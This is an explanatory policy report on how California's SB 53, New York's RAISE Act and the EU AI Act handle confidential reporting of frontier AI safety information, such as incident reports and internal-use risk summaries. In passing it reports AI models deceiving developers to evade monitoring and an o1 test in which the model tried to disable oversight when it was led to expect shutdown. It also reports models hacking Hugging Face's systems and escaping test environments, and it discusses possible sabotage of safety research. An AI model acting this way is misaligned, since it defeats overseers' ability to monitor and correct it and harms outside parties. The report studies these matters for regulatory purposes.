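# Confidential reporting of frontier AI safety information to regulators in California, New York and the European Union

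## What the three laws cover and why some reports are private

Three laws require developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models to give government authorities safety information that the public does not see. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act is much broader, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

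In California the private reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. In New York they go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. In the EU they go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

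New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the text that the legislature had first passed and replaced it with one that follows California's SB 53 almost clause by clause. Most of the definitions below therefore apply in both states.

### Who must comply

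The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a developer can pass the threshold by continuing to train an older model. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has begun to, so the duties can apply before the model is finished.

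A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. All frontier developers must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model they release. Large ones must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. New York also limits its act to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and exempts accredited New York colleges and universities doing academic research on AI.

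The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws, and it has no revenue test. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and so carries extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes this figure as a default. The regulator can also consider a model's size, training cost, energy use, benchmark results or reach, such as having at least 10,000 registered business users. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall under the EU's stricter tier but outside both state laws.

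The revenue test drew objections while SB 53 was before the legislature. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for the bill's final hearing, reprints a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups. They argued that small companies can build dangerous models too, and named the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Bommasani and colleagues had also cautioned against thresholds based on the developer's size. The legislature kept the test to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged in its findings that their models may one day need a law as well. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

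### Catastrophic risk and the four kinds of incident

Nearly everything that developers must report in the two states depends on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do so in one of three ways:

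- by giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Several exclusions narrow the term. A risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from a combination of software to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The EU's definition of "systemic risk" has no such numerical thresholds. It covers large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so a developer may have to assess a danger under EU law that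 it need not mention to regulators in California or New York.

A "critical safety incident" is an event that a frontier developer must report to the state. Both laws list the same four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts; whoever holds a copy can run the model.)
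2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three kinds require actual harm, so the theft of a model's weights is not a critical safety incident if nobody is hurt. On its natural reading, the second kind also carries over the high thresholds from the definition of catastrophic risk, so an autonomous cyberattack that cost its victims $10 million would not qualify. According to the Assembly committee, late amendments narrowed some of the categories to events that "actually result in harm", one of several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. SB 53 contains two versions of the list. Theft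 of weights that leads only to property damage counts in the chapter on whistleblowers but not in the chapter on reporting.

The fourth kind is the only one that can bring a near miss to the state's attention. The model must deceive its developer, not just a customer or a stranger, and must do so outside any evaluation designed to elicit the deception. Bommasani and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o1 model, led to believe that it would be shut down, tried to deactivate an oversight mechanism in 5% of cases. A developer would not have to report a result like that because the testers had built the situation to draw out such behavior. The same conduct during ordinary work inside the company could qualify if it showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. Under the statutes, the developer initially decides whether it did.

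In July 2026, during SB 53's first year, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Because of these limits, the law did not cover the hack, as *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported.

### What developers publish and what they send privately

Each law makes some information public and keeps some private. In California and New York, the public part consists of two documents. The first is the frontier AI framework, in which a large frontier developer explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, when it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights and how it responds to incidents. The framework must also address the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must review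 the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" these matters, while the New York State Senate's *Section 1421* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The stricter wording gives New York somewhat firmer ground for rejecting a vague framework.

The second public document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, meaning when it makes the model available to third parties for use. Smaller developers need to include little more than the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which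 outside evaluators took part. A company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it keeps for its own engineers, however capable the model is, but confidential reports to regulators partly fill this gap.

| Document | Who produces it | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework (California, New York) | Large frontier developers | The developer's website |
| Transparency report (California, New York) | All frontier developers; a fuller version from large ones | The developer's website |
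| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Cal OES; the New York office |
| Summary of risk assessments from internal use | Large frontier developers | Cal OES; the New York office |
| Summary of training data (EU) | Providers of general-purpose models | The public |
| Model Report on systemic risks and safeguards (EU) | Signatories of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice whose models carry systemic risk | The AI Office |
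| Serious incident report (EU) | Providers of models with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish their risk assessments of models they use internally. The September 2025 amendments replaced this requirement with one to send confidential summaries of the assessments to Cal OES, according to the Assembly committee.

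Both states let a developer redact even the public documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other federal or state law. The developer must describe what kind of material it has removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. It initially decides what to remove, and neither law requires it to file the full version with the state. SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies, but SB 53 has no such clause.

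### What an exemption from public-records law means

Public-records laws let people request documents that a government agency holds, and the agency must hand them over unless it can cite a legal ground for refusing. In California, the law is the Public Records Act. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press quotes the legislature's declaration that access to information about public business is "a fundamental and necessary right of every person in this state." According to a City of Seal Beach handbook, an agency may withhold a record only if a statute exempts it or the need for confidentiality clearly outweighs the public's right to see it.

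SB 53 entirely exempts three kinds of document from California's Public Records Act: incident reports to Cal OES, developers' assessments of risk from internal use, and whistleblower reports from employees who work on these risks. If a journalist asks for an incident report, Cal OES can refuse without weighing the public interest in that report or releasing a redacted version. The exemption removes the public's right to demand these documents, but it does not by itself make publishing them an offence or stop a developer from describing an incident on its own website.

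New York's Freedom of Information Law similarly presumes that every record is accessible unless it falls into one of eleven categories, the first of which covers records that another state or federal statute exempts, as the state's Committee on Open Government (2024) explains. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) places incident reports in that category. The drafters evidently meant to do the same for internal-use summaries, but the cross-reference is wrong. The exemption covers assessments submitted under section 1421, although the duty to submit them is in section 1422. The drafters probably moved the duty to a different section from the one it occupies in California's law without updating the cross-reference. A requester could argue that the summaries are therefore not exempt, but this would probably fail because section 1422 also requires the office to receive the summaries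 confidentially and restrict access to them, and the records law separately protects trade secrets.

The EU's general rule on access to documents, Regulation 1049/2001, gives any EU citizen or resident a right of access to documents the Commission holds, including those it has received from companies. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favors release. Article 78 of the AI Act also requires the authorities to respect the confidentiality of trade secrets and other information they obtain, but the Act has no blanket exemption like those in California and New York. EU citizens and residents can therefore, in principle, request a developer's Model Report, and the Commission must justify any refusal under the regulation's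 exceptions.

### Why California chose secrecy, and "trust but verify"

California's constitution requires the legislature to give a reason whenever it limits the public's right of access. Its one-sentence reason in SB 53 is that the reports may contain details that, if made public, could endanger people or "compromise the response to an incident". An incident report might, for example, describe a security hole that the developer has not yet closed. The legislature did not mention trade secrets in this reason, although other parts of the act protect them. The risk it described is a good reason to withhold dangerous details, but a weaker one for the act's exemption, which covers every report in full and has no time limit.

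The broader design comes from Bommasani and colleagues, whose report Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. Under their "trust but verify" approach, the state should rely on developers' expertise, because they know their own technology best, and make them disclose what they know, but somebody independent must be able to check the claims. Bommasani and colleagues leaned toward publication because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm and government resources are limited. They also allowed for private reporting, in which companies could give the government sensitive commercial information "at little risk" if the government kept it secure. The trade groups that opposed SB 53 focused on this condition and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries held by Cal OES.

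Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, presented the bill as building on the phrase "trust but verify" in a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the resulting division of labor, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies gain the power to verify their claims. The statute develops the companies' role much more fully than the government's. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped them. Checking a private report now depends mainly on the judgment of the officials who read it, plus whatever employees are willing to disclose.

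On 7 December 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act. The bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026). The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) endorsed the bill in *RTFB*, subject to technical fixes, saying it would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place."

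## California: incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 engineers at a frontier developer discover that one of their models has been switching off the company's monitoring and hiding this from them. They conclude that the deception counts as a critical safety incident. Under section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code (reproduced in full by the legal database Counsel Stack), the company has 15 days to report it to Cal OES. Officials there must review the report and may share it within government, but they can refuse to show it to a journalist. Unless the company disclosed the incident itself, the public would probably first learn of it from an anonymized annual report due on 1 January 2028.

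### Two deadlines

The 15 days run from the day the developer discovers the incident, which may be long after it began. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, refers to AI agents that worked "in some instances undetected for months" to hack other companies. The section also does not specify how sure a developer must be before an incident counts as discovered, and nothing in it starts the 15 days at the first reasonable suspicion. Determining whether a model's deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk may take weeks of investigation, and a company could argue that it discovered a critical safety incident only when the investigation ended.

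If the developer learns that an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must disclose the incident within 24 hours to an authority suited to the incident, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. This need not be Cal OES. If a model had helped someone release a pathogen, for instance, the appropriate authority might be a public health department.

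This duty covers only events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and the developer learns that they plan to use the model against a hospital the next day. SB 53 does not require the developer to warn the hospital or the police, because the theft has not yet injured anybody. Other laws might, and most companies would presumably give a warning anyway.

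It is also unclear whether a developer that gives the 24-hour warning must still report the incident to Cal OES within 15 days, because the 15-day duty applies "subject to" the 24-hour one. A cautious developer would do both. The September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggests that the warning replaces the report, since it gives the deadline as 15 days "unless the incident presents an imminent threat". On that reading, Cal OES might never learn of some of the most urgent incidents.

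### What a report must contain

The reporting form has to cover four items:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

A company could meet these requirements in a few paragraphs. It need not name the model, explain the cause, estimate the damage or describe what it has done to prevent a repeat. The reasons the incident qualifies for reporting are probably the most useful item for officials, who can check them against the statute.

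The question about internal use was added after the July 2025 version of the bill. The answer may affect who can read the report, because SB 53 requires Cal OES to restrict "any reports related to internal use" of frontier models to staff with a specific need to know. The legislature probably meant the periodic summaries of internal-use risks, but the wording also seems to cover an incident report about a model that the company was using internally. The section sets no such limit on access within the office for other incident reports.

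Under section 22757.13, a developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but doesn't have to. Fifteen days will often be too short to establish what happened, so Cal OES's version may stay incomplete. Elsewhere, SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. An honest first account that later proved wrong would therefore probably break no rule. Section 22757.13 also encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold.

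### The portal and the unit that runs it

Members of the public can also file reports. If a model breaks into a company's systems, that company or an outside researcher can report the event even if the developer thinks it does not qualify. Employees who work on these risks can report to the attorney general through a separate process.

Everyone else uses the same online portal. On its web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, Cal OES provides a link and a QR code for the portal and invites developers and the public to submit reports confidentially. Large developers also use the portal to submit their summaries of internal-use risks. The page quotes the clause on those summaries in full, but readers have to open the text of the bill to find out what counts as an incident or how soon to report one.

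The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a unit of Cal OES, runs the portal. The statute on the center's duties (also available from Counsel Stack) requires it to warn government agencies and outside partners of cyberattacks, help them share information and assess risks to critical infrastructure. The center works closely with the state's threat assessment system and the US Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity center. In August 2026, the Governor of California (2026) listed expanding the center's role as the state's hub for cyber threat intelligence among the steps his administration had taken.

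Such a unit is well placed to judge a report about a cyberattack, but it is less clear that it has the expertise to judge whether a model gave real help with a biological weapon or was deceiving its developer. Cal OES does have at least one specialist in AI policy, Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53 and who, according to Ziosi, has since joined the office.

### Review, and who else may see the report

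Cal OES "shall review" reports from developers but only "may review" those from the public. The distinction is understandable, since an open portal could attract many complaints about chatbots' ordinary mistakes. But if a developer wrongly decides that an incident does not qualify, a report from the victim or a researcher may be the only one submitted through the portal, and officials are free to leave it unread.

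The statute sets no deadline for the review and does not describe what it should involve. The section gives Cal OES no power to demand the developer's logs, interview its staff or order it to fix anything. The review will depend largely on the procedures that Cal OES writes for itself. Ziosi includes the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

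After receiving a report, Cal OES or the attorney general may, but need not, send it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". The list does not include other states, foreign regulators, other developers or the victims of the incident. Before sending a report, officials must "strongly consider any risks" to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. After considering these risks, they may still send the full report. The section does not require anyone to notify the developer first or to record the reasons for the decision.

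The clause covers the transmission of reports but does not mention the facts in them. The Cybersecurity Integration Center could therefore probably warn hospitals about a weakness it learned of from a report, as long as it did not forward the report. That would fit its general duty to issue warnings, although nobody appears to have tested this interpretation.

The exemption from the California Public Records Act seems to cover reports from the public as well as those from developers, but it does not apply to other records laws. A copy held by California's Legislature would come under the Legislature's own open-records law, and a copy held by a federal agency would come under the federal Freedom of Information Act. Both laws contain exceptions that might well protect the report, but officials would have to justify a refusal under those exceptions rather than under SB 53. The exemption also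 does not cover an urgent warning that a developer gives to the police, because the developer did not submit it to Cal OES. The police would have to rely on another exemption, such as the one for investigative records.

### The annual report

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents. The report covers only incidents that the office has reviewed since the preceding report. In the example above, the developer files by 16 March 2027. If officials finish reviewing the incident that year, it belongs in the report due on 1 January 2028. If they finish in 2028, it belongs in the January 2029 report, almost two years after its discovery. Cal OES does not have to include an incident that only a member of the public reported, because it does not have to review it.

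The office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything that another law prohibits it from releasing. Officials must consider nearly the same concerns before transmitting a report within government, but there the concerns are not an absolute bar.

Anonymizing the information may be difficult because few companies train models above 10^26 operations. If only one or two of them reported an incident in a given year, there would be little to aggregate, and even a one-line description could identify a company whose problems had been in the news. Cal OES might respond by publishing little more than a count of incidents, which the statute does not expressly require.

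Cal OES must publish its annual report, although SB 53 never uses the word "publish" for it. SB 53 requires the office to send the report to the Governor and, "pursuant to Section 9795" of the Government Code, to the Legislature. Section 9795 governs how agencies deliver reports to the Legislature, and it requires state agencies to post those reports on their own websites. This achieves most of what the Assembly committee proposed in July 2025, when it sought to have the attorney general publish an annual summary of all incident and whistleblower reports. The annual report is also not among the documents that SB 53 exempts from the Public Records Act, so anyone could request a copy if the office failed to post it.

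Outsiders can check whether the office has met its deadline. The California State Assembly's *State and Local Agency Reports* (2026) lists the reports the Assembly has received under section 9795 and directs readers to an online register. The register's entry for this duty, the Legislative Data Center's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives a due date of 1 January for every year from 2027 to 2038, with columns for the filing date and a link. Cal OES's own list, *Reports to the Legislature*, already includes several reports by the Cybersecurity Integration Center on subjects such as cybersecurity in schools.

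In August 2026, neither list showed a report under SB 53, and none appears to have come out since. The report was not yet overdue in early December. Cal OES does not say on the portal's web page how many incident reports it has received, and it does not seem to have disclosed the number anywhere else.

Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the Cal OES division for homeland security, testified on 10 August 2026 that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. His testimony, at a state hearing on the breach, is the clearest public sign of how the office interprets the definition. The Institute for Law & AI found it "far from clear" whether state incident-reporting laws covered the breach. If Snow's interpretation prevails, the first annual report could list almost no incidents. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety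 framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California, refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Cal OES could leave out any that fall outside the four categories.

### How the legislature narrowed the categories

The summer 2025 version of SB 53 would have covered more of these events. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, gives that version's list of critical safety incidents. By the September hearing, the bill had the wording that became law.

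| Event | July 2025 bill | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to weights, or their modification or theft | Always reportable | Reportable if death or bodily injury results |
| Catastrophic risk that materializes | Threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident, scheme or course of conduct | Threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
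| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, bodily injury or damage to money or property | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer, outside tests designed to elicit it | Always reportable | Reportable if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

The change to the first category probably matters most. Under the July bill, a developer that discovered that a foreign intelligence service had stolen its weights would have had 15 days to tell the state. Now it can wait until someone dies or is injured as a result, and by then the thieves may have had the model for months.

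Dropping property damage from the third category excluded most of the autonomous hacking that now worries legislators, since such attacks usually cause financial losses and rarely injure anyone. They can still qualify as a catastrophic risk that has materialized, but only on a very large scale. The legislature halved the number of casualties in that definition, but it also removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct". A model that stole $10 million from each of 200 companies would have passed the billion-dollar threshold in July, but might not pass it now if each theft counts as a separate incident. The July definition also covered models that assist in a cyberattack, but the enacted one covers cyberattacks only where the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. This excludes most cases where criminals use a model as a tool.

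The July bill would have sent incident reports to the attorney general, who would also have enforced the law, but the final version sends them to Cal OES. The July bill also covered incidents with any of a large developer's general-purpose models, while the final version requires reports only for models above the computing threshold.

The narrowing is practical in that injury is easier to establish than danger, and a rule covering every unauthorized access to weights could overwhelm a small office with minor cases, such as an employee opening the wrong folder. But the harm test fits badly with the legislature's stated purpose for the reports. The legislature found that timely reporting is essential to informing the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks", so that the government can respond when dangerous capabilities appear. A report that arrives only after someone has been harmed will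 often be too late for that. The Institute for Law & AI argues that mandatory reporting is useful because companies know far more than governments about the technology and may be reluctant to disclose what goes wrong. That argument is especially strong for near misses, because there are no victims who could make them public.

By late August 2026 OpenAI was also asking for SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). The word "could" would bring in some near misses, but the proposal would not restore a general duty to report stolen weights.

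In a September executive order, Newsom asked the state's Government Operations Agency for advice on extending the definition to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent ones. The agency's recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, call for expanded incident reporting. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Cal OES must still prepare its first annual report under the 2025 categories, because any new definition will come too late.

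## California: quarterly summaries of risks from companies' internal use of their models

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to regularly send Cal OES a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. These summaries could warn the office earlier than incident reports, which usually arrive after something has gone wrong. Each developer largely decides what to include, and it is unclear whether Cal OES may share the summaries.

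### Why internal use matters

AI companies usually run their strongest models internally before the public sees them. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, on 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. The interval has tended to shrink since GPT-4, but Delaney and colleagues expect that companies may become reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because releasing them would also help competitors.

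Models often have fewer safeguards inside the company than outside it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request and which companies use for research. Unlike a chatbot sold to customers, an internal model may also be able to read the company's private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems.

Delaney and colleagues identify three main dangers. A model acting on its own, or an employee misusing one, could sabotage safety research or the training of later models. Either could also copy the model's weights out of the company. An employee could also use the model to develop a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. Sabotage may be the hardest to detect, because the damage might appear only in a later model.

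Users, researchers and journalists soon start finding faults in a model once a company releases it, but nobody outside the company can do this for an internal model. Kwon and Casper contrast this lack of outside scrutiny with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in. The summaries are the only regular reports that SB 53 requires on models that the public cannot use.

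### What the clause requires

Section 22757.12(d) imposes the duty to submit these summaries in a single sentence. A company below the act's revenue threshold could train a very powerful model and use it only internally without having to send the state a summary.

The act does not define "internal use". The clause applies to all of a developer's frontier models, so it covers a released model that employees also use at work. It is less clear whether testing a model counts as using it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation. A company might argue that the clause does not cover its assessments of such tests.

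SB 53 does not specify how long a summary must be or how the developer must assess the risks. As Kwon and Casper point out, the developer does not have to hand over the underlying evaluation data. A one-page letter stating that the company had examined its internal models and found the risks acceptable might be enough. Cal OES provides no template on its web page. The office could publish one but probably couldn't make it binding, because SB 53 authorizes it to adopt rules only about federal substitutes for incident reporting.

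The main legal check on the summaries' contents is the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which covers private as well as public statements. A developer would probably violate the ban if it told Cal OES that its monitoring was effective while knowing that its model had repeatedly evaded that monitoring. It might not violate the ban if it submitted a vague summary that left out monitoring.

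A summary is due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates to Cal OES in writing. Cal OES does not have to approve the schedule, and the act does not define "reasonable". A developer could write to Cal OES that it will report once a year. If the attorney general thought this too infrequent, a court would have to decide whether the schedule was reasonable.

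The sentence ends "with written updates, as appropriate". This could mean that a developer must update its summaries when the risks change, but it more naturally refers to changes in the schedule. On that reading, a developer that reports at the end of each quarter and starts using a much stronger model on 1 April need not mention it until the end of June. That gap is much longer than the six weeks for which Mythos Preview was used internally before its announcement.

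The public may not know the schedule either. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish it, in days, in a safety protocol. Under the enacted law, they need only tell Cal OES. A journalist could try requesting the letter that sets the schedule, because the records exemption covers "a report of assessments" and a list of dates may not count as one.

### Whether a developer must make an assessment

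Read literally, the clause requires a summary of "any assessment", so a developer that has made no assessment does not have to send Cal OES anything, even a notice that it has nothing to summarize. If no summary arrives, officials may not know whether the developer missed a deadline or made no assessment.

A court could reject this reading. The California Legislature set a quarterly timetable, which would make little sense for documents that companies never had to create, and it directed courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. Researchers also tend to treat the duty as regular. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as requiring developers to assess the risks from internal use and submit quarterly summaries.

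The requirement to publish a frontier AI framework gives firmer support for a duty to assess. Each large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches "assessing and managing catastrophic risk" from internal use, and must then follow that framework. It must also describe how it reviews its assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company, another term the act leaves undefined. If a developer commits in its framework to an assessment before every major internal rollout, it breaks the law by skipping one and can be fined up to $1 million.

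How much this helps depends on what the company promises in its framework, because SB 53 sets no minimum standard for it. For example, a framework might commit the developer to assess any model that reaches a set score on a test of hacking ability. If a new model scores just below that and employees start using it for research, the developer could skip the assessment without violating its framework, and Cal OES might hear nothing about the model.

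A framework probably could not simply state that the company does not assess these risks. The enacted text requires developers to describe how they assess them, and a developer that made no assessment would have nothing to describe. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the opposite reading some support in September 2025, when it described the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks. Still, a company would be safer with a framework that committed it to very little than with one that ruled out any assessment.

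### Who may see the summaries

Cal OES must accept the summaries confidentially, protect them from unauthorized access and show them only to personnel with a specific need to know. It can refuse public-records requests for them. The developer may publish its own summary at any time.

SB 53 does not expressly require Cal OES to read the summaries. The office's duty to review covers only incident reports from developers. Officials will presumably read the summaries anyway, but the act sets no deadline and gives them no power to demand the full assessment if a summary worries them.

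The clause on passing documents to other bodies also omits the summaries, listing only incident reports and whistleblower reports. The records exemption in the next subdivision lists internal-use assessments as well. A court might infer from this difference that the drafters left the assessments out of the sharing clause on purpose. The omission could also have been an oversight, since the Legislature rewrote much of the bill in its final weeks.

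As a result, Cal OES can tell the federal government that a model has injured someone, but may not be able to forward a developer's earlier warning that the model might do so. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) find such restrictions in state laws confusing. They argue that assessments of internal models are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security, and that states often lack the resources and expertise to act on it.

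Cal OES can arguably share the summaries anyway. The clause permits sharing two kinds of document but doesn't expressly forbid sharing others. The need-to-know rule refers to "personnel" in general, so it might cover an official at another agency who needed the information to respond to a threat. The attorney general has an especially good claim to access, because only the attorney general can sue over a misleading summary, and that would be very difficult without seeing it.

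Under the Public Records Act, a California agency can share an exempt record with another government agency that agrees to keep it confidential, and the record stays exempt. This would not override the need-to-know rule, but it would remove one reason for Cal OES to hesitate to share a summary. SB 53 also leaves duties under other laws in place, so a court order or legislative subpoena might still require disclosure of a summary. The easiest route may be for Cal OES to ask the developer to send a copy directly to the other agency. Nobody appears to have tested any of these routes in public.

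Publishing the summaries would be harder to justify. The annual Cal OES report covers only critical safety incidents, so a danger described in a summary would not appear there unless an incident followed. Publishing a summary voluntarily would be hard to reconcile with the need-to-know rule. Cal OES could more safely publish the number of summaries it had received, although SB 53 does not require even that.

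The restrictions could also affect how California updates the law. The Department of Technology must consider recent evidence when it makes its yearly recommendations on the act's definitions. The summaries might contain some of the best evidence about unreleased models, but it is unclear whether the department may see them.

### The change from public to confidential

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use on their websites. They could have redacted sensitive details, as in their other public documents. The September amendments require them to send a summary to Cal OES instead. SB 53 does not require developers to keep the full assessment that a summary is based on, because the duty to keep unredacted text for five years applies only to published documents.

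The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had explained in July that it favored publishing the internal assessments because the most serious risks might emerge well before a company released a model, and transparency reports would cover only released models. It said publication would help "decisionmakers, experts, and the public" prepare. The committee also quoted the argument by Bommasani and colleagues that companies compete to improve their safety practices when outsiders can see and verify those practices.

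In September, the committee listed confidentiality among several changes meant "to address opposition concerns" and gave no separate reason for it. In its analysis, the committee repeated the point about risks before release but no longer mentioned preparing experts and the public. The Legislature also extended its finding that disclosure could threaten public safety to cover internal-use assessments.

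The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued for secrecy in their letter to the committee, saying that not requiring developers to disclose sensitive information protects it better than letting them redact it. They quoted advice from Bommasani and colleagues that specific vulnerabilities should be disclosed carefully, with advance notice to those who can fix them. They still disliked the confidential version and called quarterly reporting unnecessary.

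The advice they quoted supports redaction more than complete secrecy. It accepts that companies can publish general details about risks without undermining security, and the July bill already let them remove the sensitive parts. A stronger argument for confidentiality is that publishing an assessment may reveal that a new model exists. Charnock and colleagues note that competitors could learn of a major training run long before release. A developer can describe such a model to Cal OES without alerting its rivals.

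### What companies have said, and what they publish

No developer appears to have announced how many summaries it has sent to Cal OES, which schedule it follows or what it has reported. A developer that followed the default schedule from the day the law took effect would have sent its third summary around the start of October 2026.

Companies' public statements have mostly been about the law in general. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it listed the confidential summaries among the bill's requirements and said these requirements would formalize practices that it and many other companies already followed. In December 2025 Anthropic published a framework to comply with the law, covering the risks of cyberattacks, weapons, AI sabotage and loss of control. It was the first major AI company to detail its plans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance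 Plan* (2025). The framework describes how Anthropic assesses its models but does not report the results of its latest assessment.

Some companies have voluntarily published more about their internal models than SB 53 requires them to tell the state in private.

| Document | What it covers | Who can read it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 summary | The developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, in whatever detail it chooses | Cal OES personnel with a need to know | None required |
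| Anthropic's risk reports | Sabotage and other risks from its models, with supporting evidence | The public | METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a report on sabotage using internal materials |
| OpenAI's accounts of its internal monitoring | How it watches internal coding agents for signs of misalignment and escalates problems | The public | Not part of the accounts |
| METR's 2026 report on several companies | Risks from internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | The public | METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models |

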